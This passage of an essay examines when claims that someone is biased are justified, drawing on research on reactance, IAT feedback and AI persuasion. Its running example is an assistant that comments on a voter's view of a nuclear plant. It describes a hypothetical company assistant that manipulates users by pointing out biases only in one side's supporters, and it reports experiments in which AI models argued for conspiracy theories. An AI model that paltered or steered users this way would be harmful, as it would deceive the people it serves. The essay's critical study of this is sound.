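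The assistant's claim about Dana meets these conditions poorly. Research supports the general idea that vivid memories can inflate estimates of danger. But if Dana has said only how she plans to vote, the assistant has inferred the vivid memory from her planned vote, which is close to inferring bias from disagreement. If she brought up Fukushima herself, the assistant knows that she remembers it, but not that the memory has raised her estimate of the danger more than the accident justifies.

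The assistant also hasn't looked for anything that might offset the bias. Dana may have spent a month reading inspection reports, worked in industrial safety, or tried to write the best case for the plant before making up her mind. The assistant could have asked what else she had looked at, and her answer might have made the label unnecessary.

Ballantyne also doubts how well people judge the first two conditions. People can be too cynical about what biases others, and experiments have found that they sometimes expect more bias than there is. They also tend to explain others' behavior by character and overlook circumstances. When a cyclist crashes, onlookers think he is reckless, though he may be a careful rider who was late for an appointment. Dana may look like an anxious person when in fact she lives next to the site and would be the first to have to leave.

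The factor may also apply to the speaker, and Ballantyne warns that in such cases the argument will "explode in our hands". Sam saw the same pictures from Fukushima as Dana did, so if remembering them is enough to discredit an opinion about the plant, it discredits his as well.

He accepts that some bias claims are justified. The listener at the contest has good grounds, and so does someone who discounts climate research by scientists paid by the oil industry. In both cases an observer can verify the factor, as with the consultant paid by the plant's builder.

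### From people in general to Dana

A strong effect across a group may still be weak evidence about any one person in it. Suppose that 100 residents of the town have never seen the pictures from Fukushima, and 40 of them oppose the plant. Of another 100 residents who have seen the pictures but are otherwise similar, 60 oppose it. The pictures have raised opposition by half. But if they never turned an opponent into a supporter, 40 of those 60 people would have opposed the plant anyway. Someone who told each of the 60 that the pictures explained their view would be wrong about two-thirds of them.

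The remaining 20 did change their minds because of the pictures, but some of them may have later found good reasons to worry. The claim about Dana therefore requires more than the general finding. The pictures must also have changed her view, and they must have done so by distorting her judgement instead of informing it.

A study by Pronin and colleagues shows the same gap with real people. They asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with the average Stanford student on six traits, including dependability and selfishness. Overall, 79 rated themselves as better than average. If the 91 were typical and "average" means the middle student, no more than 45 could have been right, so at least 34 were wrong. But the data don't show which students were wrong, and an observer who told all 79 that they were not above average might be mistaken about more than half of them.

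Many experiments can't identify biased individuals because each participant sees only half of the comparison. To measure outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, Mandel and colleagues gave two groups the same problem, but one group's version had a better outcome. The groups' average ratings of the decision were 5.84 and 4.90. Someone who gave it a 6 after reading the version with the better outcome might have given it a 6 after reading the other version too. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random member of the higher group would outscore a random member of the lower group about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

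The equivalent figure was only 58% for the halo effect, in which one good quality makes a person's other qualities seem better. It was about 94% for belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. A claim about an individual is much safer when the effect is that large. No such figure exists for people who remember Fukushima and are thinking about a particular nuclear plant.

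A person's intelligence is also a weak guide to whether they are biased. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on a range of reasoning tasks. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences in people's performance that intelligence accounts for, which is about 4% to 12%.

### A label for every opinion

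A speaker who wants to call Dana biased can choose from many labels. If she agrees with her neighbours, she may be showing the bandwagon effect. If she has campaigned against the plant for years, it may be escalation of commitment, which means sticking to a course because of what one has already put into it. If she avoids the safety reports, that could be called the "ostrich effect", and if she reads them and isn't persuaded, that could be called confirmation bias.

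There are so many bias labels that one will nearly always seem to fit. Suppose a speaker has ten in mind, and each would appear to fit an unbiased person one time in five. If the labels are independent, the chance that at least one appears to fit is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. According to Behavioral Scientist's *There Is More to Behavioral Economics Than Biases and Fallacies*, researchers have no shared rule for how broadly to define a bias, so the separate names suggest a rigour that isn't there.

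Biases with different names may also share a cause. Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, propose that 17 named biases come from six basic beliefs, combined with a general tendency to process information in line with existing beliefs. One of the six is "I make correct assessments". A person who believes this about herself but not about other people will see more bias in them than in herself, which is the bias blind spot. She will also think a news report is slanted if it differs from her view. This would explain why opposing sides can each find the same report biased against them.

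Oeberst and Imhoff offer this as a proposal for discussion and allow that other causes contribute. They also argue that people can process information this way without wanting the belief to be true. If they are right, naming Dana's bias does not identify a distinct cause, and it gives the speaker no basis for suggesting that she is protecting something. This is a further reason to describe how she treated the evidence without naming the bias.

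In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2018) thinks that researchers often see biases where there are none, a tendency he calls the "bias bias". One of the three ways he says this can happen is by overlooking that small samples behave differently from large ones. For example, in any three coin tosses, two heads followed by a tail is as likely as three heads. But among the 16 possible results of four tosses, the first pattern appears in four and the second in only three. A person who expects to see the first pattern more often in a short run is right, though she may seem to misunderstand chance.

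Researchers can also mistake a sensible inference for a logical error, or random error for systematic error. The last mistake matters most for Dana. If she overestimates how many serious accidents reactors have had, she has made one error, and people with no bias make errors too. A bias would lead her to err repeatedly in the same direction. If her errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, she would overestimate five out of five vivid dangers only once in 32 times, so a speaker who had seen her do that would have some evidence of a tendency.

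Gigerenzer also reports that there is little evidence that the alleged biases harm people's health, wealth or happiness. Some of these biases are still real, since Tversky and Kahneman's participants did misjudge where the letter K tends to appear in words. But Gigerenzer's argument gives a speaker another reason to work out what someone reasoning well would conclude from Dana's information before calling Dana biased.

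### Partial on purpose

Some departures from impartial reasoning are deliberate. In *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning* (2021), the psychologists Cusimano and Lombrozo review experiments in which people approved of such departures. In one, participants read about a newly married man whose evidence pointed to a 70% chance of divorce, and thought he was more justified in believing the chance was zero. In another, a doctor had told someone that their spouse was unlikely to recover from an illness, and participants thought the person ought to be more hopeful than the evidence justified. Many people also think one should presume a friend innocent even when the evidence looks bad.

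As Cusimano pointed out in PsyPost's *People think that others ought to believe what would be morally beneficial*, these experiments show what people approve of, not how they reason. But in a later paper, *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, he and Lombrozo found that people mostly recognize their own bias when it is morally motivated, so the blind spot doesn't seem to extend to these cases. A woman who believes her brother's alibi out of loyalty may know that she is being partial, in which case a speaker who points it out tells her nothing new.

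Dana might likewise feel that she owes it to her children to assume the worst about the plant. By the standard of impartial reasoning, that would bias her estimate of the risk. She could reply that the bias is deliberate, and the speaker would then have to argue for the standard instead of just applying it. The best argument is probably that she doesn't need a biased estimate, since she could accept an accurate one and still vote against even a small risk. A speaker who sees only her vote can't tell whether she overestimates the risk or knows it is small and still finds it unacceptable.

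### Denial as proof

Dana may deny the speaker's claim. A claim is self-sealing if the person making it treats any denial as further proof, and the classic examples come from psychoanalysis. Sigmund Freud held that patients resist painful truths about themselves, so a patient who rejects the analyst's interpretation may be showing that it is correct. In a 1937 essay, he discussed the complaint that analysts play "heads I win, tails you lose" with their patients. He replied that a good analyst takes neither a plain yes nor a plain no at face value, and looks instead for indirect signs, such as new memories that fit the interpretation.

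The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory able to explain whatever anyone does gains no support from what people do. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Freud could explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation, the redirection of an impulse into something admirable. Dana's reactions likewise can't support a claim that she is biased if the speaker would put her anger down to defensiveness, her calm to denial and her agreement to insight.

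The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum thought Popper had misidentified the problem. In a 1984 book, he argued that some of Freud's claims are testable. For instance, Freud traced paranoia to repressed homosexuality, which implies that paranoia should become rarer as societies grow more tolerant. Grünbaum objected mainly to the evidence from the consulting room, where patients may come to agree with an interpretation because the analyst suggested it. Dana's agreement is weak evidence for the same reason. She may say "I suppose you're right" because the speaker sounds confident and knows the technical term.

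A person's denial that she is biased can be weak evidence that she is unbiased. Suppose there is an even chance that Dana is biased, and that 80 of 100 biased people deny it when asked, as do 95 of 100 unbiased people. Her denial then lowers the chance that she is biased from 50% to about 46% (80 in 175), while an admission would raise it to 80% (20 in 25). A denial would be evidence of bias only if biased people denied it more often than unbiased people did. In that case an admission would be evidence that she is not biased, so a speaker can't consistently treat both answers as confirmation.

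A current version of the dispute concerns the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories. Project Implicit, which runs the test's main website, uses the results to tell visitors whether they have, for example, a slight or strong automatic preference for one racial group. Critics say the scores measure little beyond what people report about their own attitudes. Ratliff and Smith, two of the project's insiders, replied that this claim is hard to reconcile with the surprise and "even resistance" that many people show at their results.

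The blog Replication Index, a committed critic of the test, compares this reply to a caricature of a psychoanalyst who puts every objection down to a defence mechanism. The comparison goes too far, because the sentence the blog quotes doesn't call every rejection defensive. Ratliff and Smith also say that nobody should use the test to diagnose individuals. But their argument has a gap, because people would be just as surprised by a wrong score as by a correct one that revealed a hidden bias, so their surprise can't show whether the score is right.

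Even a fairly good test can give many people wrong scores. Replication Index gives the example of an intelligence test whose scores correlate 0.6 with true intelligence, and says that 20% of people with above-average intelligence would score below average. If scores follow a bell curve, the figure is closer to 30%. The blog considers the Implicit Association Test much less accurate than that. It also suggests that Ratliff and Smith's treatment of the criticism may be defensive, although it objects when they make the same kind of charge.

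An experiment by Pronin and colleagues suggests why rejecting bad news looks so suspicious. Pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence, and the researchers randomly gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low score. In most pairs, the high scorer thought the test was more valid than their partner did. In those pairs, high scorers thought that their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion of the test (5.00 on a 7-point scale) more than their own score had influenced theirs (3.67). Low scorers thought the scores had influenced both of them about equally. Because the scores were random, students who accepted a high score had no better reason for their opinion than students who dismissed a low one.

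### What would count against the claim

Before telling Dana that she is biased, a speaker can ask themselves what evidence would convince them that she isn't. A speaker who has good grounds for the claim can usually name some.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Dana's memory of Fukushima inflates her estimate | Her estimate is close to the accident record, or no higher than those of similar people who barely remember the accident |
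| Dana dismisses reassuring reports too easily | She raises the same objections to alarming reports with the same faults |
| Sam underestimates what might go wrong | His earlier forecasts of costs and delays were too high about as often as they were too low |

It helps to decide which answer would be acceptable before hearing from Dana, because afterwards it is easy to find fault with whatever she says. The evidence must also be something she could provide. Nobody can prove that a memory had no influence, but she can show how she treated two reports. If the speaker has a stake in the vote, someone else should judge the result. Ballantyne gives the example of journal editors and heads of department, who step aside from decisions in which they may be biased.

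If Dana passes one of these checks, the speaker should withdraw the claim it tested, though she may still have other biases. Switching to another label instead would make the accusation self-sealing again. If the speaker can't think of anything that would count against the claim, it is better to ask Dana how much Fukushima affects her view. If nothing would satisfy Sam except Dana's voting for the plant, his only evidence of her bias is that she disagrees with him.

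## How people react when told they are biased

Dana might answer the assistant's remark with anger and a string of objections. She may feel that the assistant is trying to make her decision for her, dislike what the remark implies about her, or have good reason to think it false. These causes are hard to tell apart by her reaction, but they call for different replies. A speaker should back off after being pushy and withdraw the claim if it is wrong.

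### A threatened freedom

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm used the term reactance for the motive to restore a freedom that people feel is threatened. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) divides the process into four steps. It starts with a freedom that a person believes she has and can use, whether to act or to hold an opinion. Dana, for example, knows that she can vote as she likes. Something then makes the freedom harder to exercise, and she notices. Any attempt to persuade her can do this to some extent.

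The threat arouses anger and counterarguments, which should be stronger the more the freedom matters to her. Finally, she tries to restore the freedom. She may do the opposite of what the speaker wants, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. For example, someone might drink more after seeing a warning about alcohol. She may also restore the freedom indirectly, by thinking less of the speaker, denying that there is a problem or growing fonder of the threatened option. Dana might decide that the assistant speaks for the plant's builder, or go from mildly opposing the plant to campaigning against it.

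Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, so researchers inferred it from its supposed effects and could always blame it when a message failed. In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tried to measure it in two experiments, one on flossing and one on students' drinking. Participants read a message, rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated it made them, and wrote down what they had been thinking. Coders then counted the negative thoughts about the message.

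Dillard and Shen tested whether reactance is only anger, only counterarguing, both working separately, or both too intertwined to separate. The last possibility fitted the data best, and a 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants supported it. Since bad grammar can also annoy readers, researchers now ask separately whether readers felt that the message threatened their freedom.

The newest meta-analysis, Jingyuan Shi and Zixi Li's *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), combines 33 studies. Forceful wording produced more reactance than mild wording (a correlation of 0.20). If scores follow bell curves, a random reader of the forceful version would show more reactance than a random reader of the mild one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if wording made no difference. Angrier readers were less persuaded (a correlation of −0.23), as were readers with more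 negative thoughts (−0.18).

These effects are modest. The last two figures don't show that anger prevented persuasion, since people may have been angrier because they already disagreed. *Ditch the directives*, a Hong Kong Baptist University press release, claims that forceful language drives audiences to do the exact opposite of what they are asked. The correlations don't show this, because a reader can be unpersuaded without doing the opposite.

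*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants in total, and found widely varying results. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the link between reactance and failed persuasion in those studies was consistent but fairly weak. Messages with more forceful features, such as "must" and exclamation marks, did not reliably provoke a stronger reaction.

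Most of this research is about health advice, and none of these figures come from telling people they are biased. The closest example is an experiment on organ donation. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* quotes the experiment's forceful message, which began "Stop the denial!" and later said what "a reasonable person would" do. Like a claim of bias, this implies that anyone who disagrees isn't thinking properly. But the message also gives an order, so the experiment can't show how people would react to the implication alone.

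People sometimes also feel reactance when they see a threat to someone else's freedom, according to *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026). A supporter of the plant who tells the town meeting that Dana is biased may therefore annoy her neighbours as well as her.

### A threatened self-image

Telling Dana that she is biased can hurt her even if it leaves her entirely free to choose, because it suggests that she is less fair or sensible than she thought. Most of the evidence on this comes from the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task that gives many people a result indicating racial bias.

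In *Self-Other Asymmetries in the Perceived Validity of the Implicit Association Test*, Mendonça, Mata and Vohs (2019) gave people invented test results and asked how well the test measures true attitudes. Some participants believed the result was their own, and others believed it was typical of other people. A person who doubts the test only because of its flaws should doubt it equally in both cases.

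In one of the experiments, with 74 people in the analysis, the result indicated either strong or weak prejudice. Participants trusted an unflattering result much less when it was about themselves than when it was about someone else, and a flattering one much more. But people know more about their own attitudes than about other people's, so they might reasonably find a surprising result about themselves harder to believe.

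A later experiment dealt with that objection. Its 184 participants first rated their own attitude towards Black people, or guessed other people's, on a nine-point scale. They then saw a result that was up to two points better or worse than their answer. Someone who only compares the result with what she already believes should doubt a better result as much as one that is worse by the same amount.

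| Result that participants saw | Trust in the test when the result is their own | Trust when it is other people's |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prejudice (scale of 1 to 7) | 2.25 | 4.53 |
| Little or no prejudice (1 to 7) | 5.40 | 3.24 |
| Worse than they had stated (1 to 9) | 3.32 | 4.42 |
| Better than they had stated (1 to 9) | 5.18 | 4.66 |

Participants trusted the test far more when their own result was flattering than when it was unflattering, but this hardly mattered when they judged other people's results. Some had rated themselves so near the top of the scale that their flattering result was less than two points from their own rating, which could have made it easier to believe. But the pattern remained when Mendonça and colleagues excluded them.

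This is good evidence that self-image affects how people judge claims about their biases. It can lead them to accept a claim as well as reject one, so a speaker who worries only about defensive listeners will overlook those who agree too easily. If the assistant told Dana that her reasoning showed no bias, she would probably examine that claim less carefully than she should.

### A good reason to doubt the claim

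Researchers often count any doubt about the Implicit Association Test (IAT) as defensiveness. In *Defensive Responding to IAT Feedback* (2017), the psychologist Jennifer Howell and her colleagues analyzed archived data from 219,426 people and ran an online experiment with 1,225. In both, people rejected their result most when it differed from the attitudes they had reported.

*Less Biased Yet More Defensive*, a later study, lists the three statements that this line of research uses to measure defensiveness. People score high if they agree that the test "does not reflect anything about my thoughts or feelings", and if they deny that it captures something important about them or reflects their automatic feelings. A statistician who had concluded that the test is unreliable would give the same answers as someone who found the result too upsetting to accept.

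Replication Index's *Interpreting discrepancies between Self-Perceptions and IAT scores* (2022) puts the correlation between people's scores on two occasions at 0.2 to 0.5. Even at 0.5, according to the blog, someone who scores above average has only a 75% chance of doing so again. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance is lower, about 56% at a correlation of 0.2 and 67% at 0.5. A person whose single result contradicts much of what she knows about herself therefore has some reason to trust her other evidence instead.

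People may also be less defensive than the research suggests. In an earlier study by Howell and others, cited by Replication Index, White, Black and biracial participants had average defensiveness scores between 2.31 and 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 4. The average participant was therefore slightly closer to accepting the result than to rejecting it. Rejection rose with the gap between the result and people's stated attitudes, but the correlation among White participants was 0.16, so the gap accounted for less than 3% of the differences in how much they rejected the result.

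*Less Biased Yet More Defensive* examined two samples of 4,000 White Americans whose results indicated a preference for White people. How strongly people rejected the result was almost unrelated to the size of the preference, with correlations of 0.02 and 0.00. Because everyone's result indicated this preference, the figures can't show whether biased people reject the claim more often than unbiased people do. But they don't support treating a fierce denial as a sign of a strong bias.

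To test whether people reject feedback because they have reason to doubt it, researchers could give some participants accurate feedback and others false feedback, show everyone the evidence behind it, and check whether participants reject the false feedback more often. The experiments by Mendonça and colleagues can't test this because all the results given to participants were invented, but they do separate the effect of self-image from that of expectation. Experiments that change only a message's wording come closest to isolating the effect of feeling that one's freedom is threatened, though forceful wording may also sound rude or less credible.

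### Softening the news or assigning blame

In *Reducing defensive responding to implicit bias feedback*, Vitriol and Moskowitz (2021) tested a gentler way of telling people they are biased. In their first experiment, 478 White Americans took the Implicit Association Test, and all received the same harsh result. Half had first read a message that described unconscious racial bias as "extremely common" and "quite normal", and said that people can control it once they know about it.

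The message reduced average doubt about the test from 5.03 to 4.74 on a seven-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. In this experiment, it had no clear overall effect on how biased people thought they were. But when Vitriol and Moskowitz combined four samples totaling 1,489 people, those who had read the message doubted the test less and were more aware of bias. The researchers report that some of the effect remained about six months later.

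Every participant received a false result, in that it didn't depend on how they had done on the test. The researchers also exaggerated how widely scientists accept the test. Participants were therefore right to doubt what they read, but the researchers counted their doubt as defensiveness. The gentle message made participants a little more willing to believe something untrue. It also began by saying that the test does not guarantee that a person is biased, so the claim its readers were asked to accept was weaker.

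Scaife, Stafford and colleagues (2020), in *To Blame?*, found no sign that blaming people for a bias increases their resistance. Students at the University of Sheffield played a game in which they had less than a second to decide whether to shoot a man who might be armed. An experimenter then pretended to analyse their choices. In one experiment, with 116 students in the analysis, the experimenter told some that they were to blame for their racial bias and others that they were blameless. The two groups later scored about the same on the Implicit Association Test. Blame was hard to remove, since 49 of the 56 students told they were blameless reported feeling guilty and 23 felt blamed.

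Another experiment, with 162 students, compared blame with no feedback at all. Students who were told they were to blame felt more anxious but also had a much stronger intention to change their behaviour (an average of 5.03, compared with 3.48), a large difference of 0.85 standard deviations. But the other students had heard nothing about being biased and so had little reason to plan a change, which means the comparison can't show that blame works better than calmly stating the same result.

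The students also had little chance to disagree. In the earlier experiment, when some interrupted to explain or deny their bias, the experimenter told them to wait until the end. The feedback was scripted, so some students who resolved to change may have accepted an inaccurate diagnosis from an authority. Scaife and colleagues point out that most people do show some bias on the test, which makes the script less misleading than it sounds. They acknowledge that students who already reject racism may be unusually receptive.

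Sixty students from the blame and blameless groups came back six months later, though people who regretted taking part were probably less likely to return. Sixty-eight per cent said the experience had made them less likely to make prejudiced judgements, but their test scores were back at the level of students who had received no feedback. A strong reaction on the day, whether anger or a resolution to change, is therefore limited evidence of a bias claim's effect.

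### From prejudice to ordinary biases

All these experiments are about racial prejudice, and few labels hurt as much as "racist". Nobody would think Dana wicked for remembering Fukushima, so being told she shows availability bias should threaten her self-image less. It may still hurt if she thinks she is being accused of being irrational or taking sides.

The threat to Dana's freedom could be greater because the remark weighs against a decision she is about to make. She also didn't ask for the remark. Howell and her colleagues found that people assigned to take the Implicit Association Test rejected an unwelcome result more than people who chose to take it. Dana is likely to resist more if an assistant comments on her thinking when she has only mentioned her vote than if she has asked it to check her letter to the newspaper.

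Dana can also judge the claim about her more easily than people can judge a claim about their automatic associations, which are hard to inspect. She can list her reasons for opposing the plant and compare her estimate with the accident record. More of her pushback may therefore be reasoned, and a speaker who treats it as defensiveness will miss more good objections.

Dana's situation was closer to that of the Stanford students in the study by Pronin and colleagues than to that of the people in the racial bias experiments. The students rated themselves against the average student, then read a description of how people tend to rate themselves too highly. Most of those who had put themselves above average stood by their ratings. More than half of them could have been right, so they were not necessarily being stubborn.

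### How a bias claim can feed a quarrel

Believing that an opponent is biased also affects the person who believes it. In 2008, the psychologists Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin found that people saw those who disagreed with them as biased, and that this perception helped explain why they chose to confront opponents instead of cooperating with them. Participants who were prompted to see an opponent as biased became more combative, which suggests that the perception was a cause of the conflict and not just an excuse for it.

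Others then saw the combative participants as biased and less worthy of cooperation. Kennedy and Pronin called the result a spiral, in which each side's hostility confirms the other side's low opinion of it. An assistant could start one by talking only to Sam. If it tells him that opponents of the plant suffer from availability bias, he may stop explaining the reactor's safety features to them and try to outvote them instead. Dana would see a neighbour who no longer listens, and conclude that he had made up his mind before looking at the evidence.

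Telling Sam that both sides are biased avoids suggesting that only his opponents are at fault, but people seem to find a fault more acceptable when they hear that it is common. In 2015, the management researchers Michelle Duguid and Melissa Thomas-Hunt found that telling people that stereotyping is common can make them stereotype more. Participants who read that it is widespread expressed more stereotypes than those who read that it is rare. In another experiment, working professionals who had read that it is widespread were less willing to work with someone who didn't fit a stereotype.

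The effect depends on what else the message includes. The professionals were more willing to work with such a person if they had instead read that most people try to overcome their stereotypes. Vitriol and Moskowitz likewise argue that a speaker who calls bias common should make clear that it is unacceptable and within a person's control. Their first experiment measured doubts about a test and awareness of bias, not stereotyping, so it neither replicates nor overturns the work by Duguid and Thomas-Hunt.

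Saying "I do this too" can therefore make a remark about availability bias less insulting, but it can also suggest that Dana needn't do anything about it. The effect may be weaker in her case than with stereotypes, because few people think overestimating a danger violates a social norm. Even so, the speaker can avoid the problem by explaining how she could check her estimate.

### Why anger is a poor test for manipulation

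Dana can't rely on irritation to warn her that someone is manipulating her. People feel reactance only when they notice a threat, and the company has hidden what makes its remarks unfair, which is that it points out biases only to opponents. One polite sentence about Fukushima may not annoy her at all. She would probably be furious if she compared her conversation with Sam's, but the comparison would already have shown her what the company was doing.

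Researchers ask about manipulation when they measure whether people feel that their freedom is under threat. One of Dillard and Shen's four statements, which *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* also uses, is "The message tried to manipulate me." Agreement shows how the message seemed to the reader. An honest but tactless speaker may seem manipulative, and a careful manipulator tries not to.

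Honest messages can provoke reactance. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, conclude that telling conservatives how widely climate scientists agree may do so, though they found no meta-analytic evidence that the messages backfire. The scientists do agree, even if hearing about it annoys some people. Similarly, the nurse would have been right to speak even if the sleepless doctor had snapped at her.

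Calm acceptance isn't reassuring either, because people can become less resistant without being given good reasons. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which a controlling message produced more reactance than a supportive one among people who felt safe and certain, but not among people who felt uncertain. Someone who first makes Dana doubt her own judgement, as Irving might do to Tonya, could then push her harder without making her angry. People who repeatedly fail to regain a freedom may also feel defeated and stop resisting, which an observer could mistake for agreement.

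Mixed feelings may have a similar effect. In *Internal conflict and prejudice-regulation*, Rothman, Vitriol and Moskowitz (2022) told some of their 507 participants that a test had found them racially biased. The results were again invented. Hearing this made people doubt the test more, but less so if they reported positive and negative emotions at the same time. The researchers see this as a helpful openness to feedback, though in this experiment it meant being more open to a false result.

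A company that tests several ways of telling people they are biased, and keeps the one that annoys them least, will cause less anger than an honest neighbour who speaks once and unrehearsed, whatever the company is selling. If enough companies did this, irritation could become a better sign of honesty than of manipulation.

Anger is more useful for recognising pressure than for judging whether a claim of bias is fair. If an assistant mentions Dana's bias each time she brings up the vote, she is right to feel pressured, and she can tell it to stop without deciding whether the claim is true. To find out whether the claim is fair, she has to ask what it is based on and whether the assistant would say the same kind of thing to Sam.

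### Gentler wording as courtesy or technique

Several changes in wording seem to lower resistance. Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance* recommends giving a reason, offering more than one option and writing "could" instead of "must". In an experiment with 814 people, *Antecedents to psychological reactance* (2015) found that offering a choice reduced reactance, especially when the rest of the message was forceful.

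Explanations may also help. *Don't touch that dial*, a study of thermostats that change their own settings, found that explaining the changes reduced people's anger by about a third of a standard deviation. For feedback about prejudice, APS's *Admitting You Have a Problem* (2017), a conference session programme, suggests letting people predict their result beforehand. It also mentions self-affirmation, in which people first reflect on something they value about themselves.

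Some of these changes are just good manners. "You could compare your estimate with the accident record" replaces an order with a suggestion, but the evidence is the same and Dana can reject it as easily as before. An explanation helps her more because it gives her something to inspect. If the speaker, before offering an opinion, asks her to guess how much Fukushima affects her view, her answer might also show that the claim is wrong.

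Self-affirmation is harder to classify. It adds no evidence, but a person who feels secure may find it easier to consider an unwelcome truth, and also to accept an unwelcome falsehood. The gentle message that Vitriol and Moskowitz used had that drawback, since it lowered people's doubts about an invented result. A fair test of such wording would include both true and false bias claims. The wording would be helping people judge if it made them accept more of only the true claims, but mainly wearing down their resistance if it made them accept more of both. In the second case, a speaker with weak grounds for the claim should not use it.

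Reminding people they may refuse can also serve either purpose. Hidden Brain's *You're Not the Boss of Me* lists a 2013 meta-analysis by Christopher Carpenter whose title calls "but you are free" a "compliance-gaining" technique. The assistant can truthfully tell Dana her vote is up to her, and show it means this by dropping the subject if she doesn't want to check her estimate. The online shop's assistant could tell her she is free to cancel her coffee subscription, then show her another page of reasons to stay.

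## What changes when the speaker is an AI

Suppose a friend and an AI assistant both tell Dana that she shows availability bias. If they know the same things about her, they have equally good grounds for the claim, and neither has told her anything about the plant. But she may be less inclined to argue with the assistant. It may also remember a year of her conversations and be talking to thousands of her neighbours, and the company that runs it may gain from the vote.

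### Whether people argue back

When someone tells Dana that she is biased, her reply may include evidence that they are wrong. She might tell a friend, for example, that she has spent a month reading inspection reports. Experiments that the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino and his co-author Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* suggest that she might not bother to tell an AI assistant.

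In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to an AI chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies, under instructions to argue against the participant's view. People who believed they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, said "but" and "however" less often, gave fewer reasons for their own view, and changed their minds more.

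In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said it can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is hard-coded. Tomaino thinks people enjoy changing someone's mind and make less effort when they expect to fail. Arguing also makes people think of reasons for their own position, which strengthens it. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants it could change its mind, asked them to try to persuade it, or had it send a single message they couldn't reply to.

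Other experiments have found no such difference. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), 200 people who discussed controversial policies in Hebrew adopted the views of AI and human partners to a similar extent, though an experiment of that size could miss a modest difference. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study in which the conversations worked whether or not people recognised the AI as an AI. By contrast, Tormala and Lu, whose research is described in a Stanford article (2025), found that people were more receptive to opposing messages when told that an AI had written them. People considered the AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person.

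It is therefore unclear how much less Dana would argue with an assistant, but any drop would matter more for a claim about her bias than for one about reactors. The assistant can check an accident record without her help, but it can often check a claim about her thinking only against what she says. If she doesn't mention the inspection reports, it will keep attributing her vote to a memory. And if she assumes that software has no stake, she is less likely to ask why it brought up her bias.

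### Whether the truth has an advantage

AI systems can now out-argue very skilled people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human experts, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive, apparently because it supplied more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI limited to replying at human speed and length.

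An assistant that only gives a label, such as "That is availability bias", doesn't use this advantage. But to convince Dana that the label was right, it could search everything Dana had written and list a dozen signs of bias within seconds. Most of them might be ones that would appear in anyone's messages.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether listeners can tell good arguments from bad ones during a conversation. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for or against it. Another AI fact-checked the theories and rated 91% of them false. The table shows how far belief moved towards the AI's side on a scale from 0 to 100.

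| Model | AI argues for the theory | AI argues against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When the models were free to lie, truth had no consistent advantage. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, was told to raise belief in the theories but mostly refused and argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. In the first experiment, people who heard arguments for the theory found them stronger than people who heard arguments against it found theirs, and they thought the AI was no more biased. Across all the experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in either direction, while frequent AI users changed theirs less.

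The third row is the closest to Dana's situation, because the company's assistant tells her nothing false. Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of its arguments for a theory by about two-thirds, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. But in the quarter of those conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. An assistant that points out only opponents' biases is also paltering, and a rule against false statements would weaken this kind of influence but not end it.

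After a second conversation corrected the false claims made by the first model in the table, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But someone has to know that a correction is needed, and a fact-checker would find no mistake in the company's remark to Dana.

### What the assistant remembers

An assistant with memory could have better grounds than most friends for telling someone they are biased. One that had helped Dana for a year might have a record of her estimates, and could check whether she regularly overestimates vivid dangers.

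The assistant would also have to count the estimates that don't fit the pattern. If Dana had made 40 estimates and had no bias, about 20 would be too high, and an assistant could quote five of those and sound convincing without having shown any bias. It might also bring up things she said for another purpose. Her remark in March about sleeping badly after a documentary may be relevant to her estimate in June, but she didn't make it for use in an argument about her vote.

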